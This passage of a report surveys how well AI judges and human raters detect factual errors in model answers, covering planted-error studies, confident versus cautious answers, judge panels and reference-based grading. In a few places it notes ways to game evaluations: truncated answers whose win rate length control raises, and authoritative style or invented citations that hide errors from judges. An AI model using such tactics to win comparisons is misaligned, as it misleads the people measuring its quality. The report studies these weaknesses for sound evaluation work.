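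In one experiment, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, so the shortened answers must have lost almost every time. A polite refusal might do better because it is at least a complete answer, but it gives the user just as little information about the question.

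Length control can raise the win rate of a model whose short answers nearly always lose, because the regression can attribute the losses to length and then remove that effect. It raised the win rate of the shortened GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%, or to 12.2% after the researchers added a safeguard against such manipulation. A model that often refuses in one sentence might benefit in the same way, whether or not it refuses the right questions.

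## How well judges detect false statements

In the worked example on win rates, we assumed that a judge notices 30% of new errors and that each noticed error lowers an answer's chance of winning by 40 percentage points, so each new error lowers it by 12 points on average. Researchers can measure this loss by planting errors in otherwise good answers. They can also make a model write more or less confidently and see how many of its errors people find.

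### Planted errors in pairs of answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer each of 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited by hand any answers that didn't follow the instructions. Half of the answers were about 100 words long and half about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three had factual errors (one minor, about three minor, or about three major), and two had spelling or grammar mistakes but no factual errors. For a question about dealing with stress, the answer with minor errors suggests meditating with a professional called John Zen. The one with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

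GPT-4, Claude-1 and 377 crowd workers compared every kind of answer with every other kind in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. Wu and Aji turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If answers A and B have ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the expected score of A is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) ÷ 400))

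where a win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. The table applies this formula to the published ratings. It gives the expected score of the correct 100-word answer against five other kinds, so 50% would mean no preference:

| Opponent of the correct 100-word answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
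| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Correct, but with grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |

Crowd workers hardly penalised false statements, and they penalised several major errors less than they penalised shortened answers. GPT-4 penalised errors much more heavily, but it  penalised short answers more than several minor errors, and grammar mistakes slightly more than major factual errors. One minor error lowered an answer's score by about 10 points with GPT-4, close to the 12 points in the worked example, and by only about 2 points with crowd workers.

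A judge can also detect an error but give it little weight. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found cases where it had detected major errors but still preferred the false answer to a short correct one.

This is partly because GPT-4 was prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail together. When Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone, the expected score of the short correct answer against the long one with several minor errors rose from 35% to 72%. The same change didn't help crowd workers, who rated short answers with and without major errors as almost equally accurate.

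These results are from 2023, and current judges probably notice more errors. The questions were also easy and needed no special knowledge, so the errors should have been fairly easy to spot. A wrong birth year in a biography of a little-known person looks much less suspicious than Floga.

### Confident and cautious answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A second group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between texts. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

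Some of that difference may come from errors in the labels, which make an effect look weaker than it is. Crowd workers agreed closely on what counts as a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on factual errors (0.64).

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers looked for factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the answers:

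| Style of the answers | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so their percentages are uncertain, and they knew what the experiment was testing. But the crowd workers' result, based on about 300 answers per style, is the opposite of what one would expect if confident answers contained at least as many errors as cautious ones.

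Cautious answers also received the lowest quality ratings, and perceived assertiveness correlated strongly with quality (0.68). Raters may not have disliked the hedging itself, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and people may also find good answers more assertive. Still, when a model hedges, raters seem to like its answers less and to be more likely to find the errors in them.

Light fine-tuning on firm answers should make errors harder to notice. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models sounded far more authoritative after training on ChatGPT's conversations, which may have made their errors harder to spot. Model judges may have similar weaknesses. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists several, including authority bias, in which authoritative references sway the verdict, so an invented citation could help a false answer win.

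### Errors the judge can't recognise

A judge without reference material can recognize a factual error only if it knows the fact. If one answer places Benedict in Texas and the other in Hubbard County, a judge that doesn't know where Benedict is can only go by how plausible and well written each answer is. The chance that an error affects the verdict is roughly the chance that the judge knows the fact, times the chance that it then notices the conflict, times the chance that it gives the error enough weight to change its choice. With invented values of 50%, 80% and 75%, only 30% of errors would count against the answer. More careful reading could raise the second probability, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

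Errors about obscure facts should be the hardest to detect, because even the very capable models that Calderon and colleagues tested had more trouble recalling such facts. Reasoning helped the models recall them, so a judge that reasons about each claim before giving its verdict should catch more errors than one that answers at once. However, Calderon and colleagues didn't test the models as judges.

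Judges can probably catch errors about facts the model forgot during fine-tuning more easily than unsupported guesses. A judge larger than the base model most likely knows whatever the base model knew, but facts the base model never learned are more likely to be obscure, and so unknown to the judge too.

JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers that differ in correctness. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) reports that even GPT-4o performed close to chance on JudgeBench's hard pairs. GPT-4o is from 2024, so this result is a poor guide to how well current judges perform, but it shows that a judge can agree well with people on ordinary prompts and still fail when the choice depends on which answer is right.

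### Stronger judges

Better judges might eliminate these problems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges, four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family and four successive MiniMax releases, with two other models for comparison. One test was LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult for judges. The smallest judge, a Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, chose the right answer in 46% of pairs, slightly worse than chance. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model reached 68%, and the best model, GLM-5.1, reached 90%.

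The MiniMax models were also less biased than the smallest judge. Yang and colleagues measured verbosity bias by adding a fixed piece of harmless padding to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for the smallest judge and roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the MiniMax models in 12% to 15%.

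Better judges help, but a newer version isn't always a better judge. No MiniMax release did significantly better than the one before it on any of the pairwise tests. On a sample of almost 2,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the best judge agreed with the human voters only 74% of the time, and some of those voters presumably overlooked errors themselves.

These tests also don't separately measure how well a judge detects false statements. A judge can become less sensitive to padding and answer order without learning more facts. Even a judge that recognises every error still has to weigh those errors against clarity and completeness when it picks a winner.

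### Panels of judges

Majority voting among several judges works well if they make different mistakes, because the others can outvote the one that is wrong. But if all the judges lack the fact needed to spot an error, they will all miss it.

Yang and colleagues calculate a panel's accuracy from the accuracy of one judge, *p*, the number of votes, *K*, and the correlation between errors, *ρ*. Each comparison has its own probability *q* that a vote is right, which varies across comparisons:

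*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1 ÷ *ρ* − 1

The panel is right when more than half of the *K* votes are right. A high *ρ* pushes *q* towards 0 or 1, so nearly all votes on a given comparison are right or nearly all are wrong.

If five votes are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the majority will be right only 81% of the time, barely better than a single vote. The researchers measured similar or higher correlations between repeated votes from the same judge on LLMBar, at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen. The formula that accounts for correlation typically predicted accuracy on LLMBar to within a percentage point, while predictions that assumed independence were off by about eight points.

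Repeated votes from one model are an extreme case, but panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. Laddha and colleagues had small models grade single answers as right or wrong. They tested all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best judges, and the best panel was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. Letting judges debate before the final verdict lowered accuracy in every set-up tested.

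In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether different kinds of judge make the same mistakes. They compared language models with two "decision models", Jev and Decider, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. The judges graded essays, chatbot answers and dialogues on 5,003 separate criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. For Decider, the share was 86.5%. More expensive versions of the language models repeated those errors too.

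Most of these criteria concern quality rather than facts, and an "error" here means a disagreement with human raters. Some of the shared errors may therefore have occurred because the judges applied a different standard from the raters, or because the raters were wrong. There is perhaps more reason to expect judges to share factual errors, since models trained on similar text probably lack many of the same obscure facts.

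### Grading one answer against a reference

The judge's task is much easier when it is given the right answer. It only has to check whether another answer matches, without having to recall the fact or choose between styles. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 TriviaQA questions. Nine models answered the questions, and various judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect.

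The researchers measured agreement with people using Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.87 to 0.88. Individual people reached 0.96 when compared with the majority of three. Even the best judges gave some models overall scores up to five points away from the human scores, more than several of the accuracy drops measured after fine-tuning.

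A judge with a reference answer can catch most plainly false names but is much less reliable on incomplete answers. For example, one question asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, excluding Lady Jane Grey. An answer that names James I instead of Henry VIII contains a wrong entity, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers with this kind of error. An answer that lists "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" without their numbers is under-specified, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 33.9% of under-specified answers.

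When in doubt, most judges seemed to mark an answer as correct. Thakur and colleagues estimated this tendency by assuming that a judge either gives the right verdict or guesses. When guessing, GPT-4 Turbo chose "correct" an estimated 69% of the time and Llama 3 70B 90% of the time. These estimates are rough and fit poorly with the paper's finding that the best judges wrongly rejected answers more often than they wrongly accepted them. Some weaker judges made more obvious errors, accepting "Yes" or "Sure" as an answer to many trivia questions.

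Simpler methods may be enough for ranking models. Checking whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did. Unlike exact match, this check accepts a correct answer inside a full sentence.

Laddha and colleagues gave 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters a similar task, mostly on mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. The most accurate, Phi-4, correctly judged 89.6% of 64,824 answers. The top judges were right on 92% to 97% of mathematics answers but only 76% to 80% of answers on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Most of the top judges' mistakes were the same, though a few may be errors in the automatic answer key.

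A model that detects false statements well may not be good at judging overall quality. When the same 16 models scored conversations from 1 to 5, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, and its scores correlated weakly (0.21) with those of two much larger models. A developer who needs both a factual score and a preference score may therefore want a different judge for each.

### Gaps in the reference

References are rarely complete, and a judge may rely on one too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which are regularly replaced by new documents. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date. The answers with planted errors cited a document that had already been replaced. The judge was given the titles, dates and summaries of that document and its replacement, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements.

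With a correct record, three of the four judges caught all 48 errors and the fourth caught 47. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those outdated documents as still in force. The table gives the number of errors caught among the 24 affected answers:

| Judge | Both documents, no record | With the incomplete record | With the incomplete record and a warning |
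|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges caught fewer errors with the incomplete record than with no record, even though they still had the documents that had let them find many of those errors. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" hardly helped. When warned that the record might omit replacements, the three stronger judges caught most of the additional errors they had missed with the incomplete record.

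A correct record also reduced false alarms. Without a record, each judge wrongly flagged six to nine of the 48 documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced. With the correct record, three judges flagged none of them and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged four.

The test covers only one kind of error in one collection of documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller for biographies or trivia. Shah and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which judges given a wrong reference answer often ignored it. How much a judge relies on a reference probably depends on how the prompt presents it.

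With FActScore, a gap in the source makes a true claim look false instead of hiding an error. This is safer for catching falsehoods, but it penalises models for true claims that the source doesn't contain.

Searching for evidence lets a judge check more statements than a fixed record does, but it also introduces errors, as the web-based checks by Abu Ahmad and colleagues showed. Those checks were of scientific claims, which are probably harder to check than most.

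### Checklists and cost

Another option is to give the judge a list of specific points to check. Rao and Callison-Burch included a set of chemistry answers that teaching assistants had already marked against a checklist for each question. Three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with the teaching assistants on 76% to 79% of the points. They agreed with people 70% to 80% of the time on a similar set of health answers.

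A checklist of expected points mainly helps a judge find omissions. An answer can contain every point on the list and also a false statement that the list doesn't cover. To catch the false statement, a judge has to start from the claims in the answer itself, as FActScore does.

Checking many claims is no longer expensive. The 5,003 verdicts in Rao and Callison-Burch's study cost about $1.80 with Luna, $4.20 with DeepSeek and $20 with Gemini. Jev cost six cents, and its accuracy was significantly lower than a language model's in only four of 27 comparisons. If each answer to the 241 factual prompts in AlpacaEval contained 20 claims, there would be 4,820 to check, so the verdicts might cost about the same. Splitting the answers into claims and finding evidence would cost extra, and long source documents could add a lot. Human checking of the 241 answers would cost nearly $1,000 at the $4 per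 biography that Min and colleagues paid.

Short verdicts can reduce the cost further. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens with reasoning of up to 8,192. Phi-4 was slightly more accurate with short verdicts (89.6% compared with 87.2%), as were most judges on mathematics. Reasoning helped more often on tasks that needed common sense. For example, it raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. All these judges had a reference answer. Reasoning may help more without one, because the judge also has to recall the fact.
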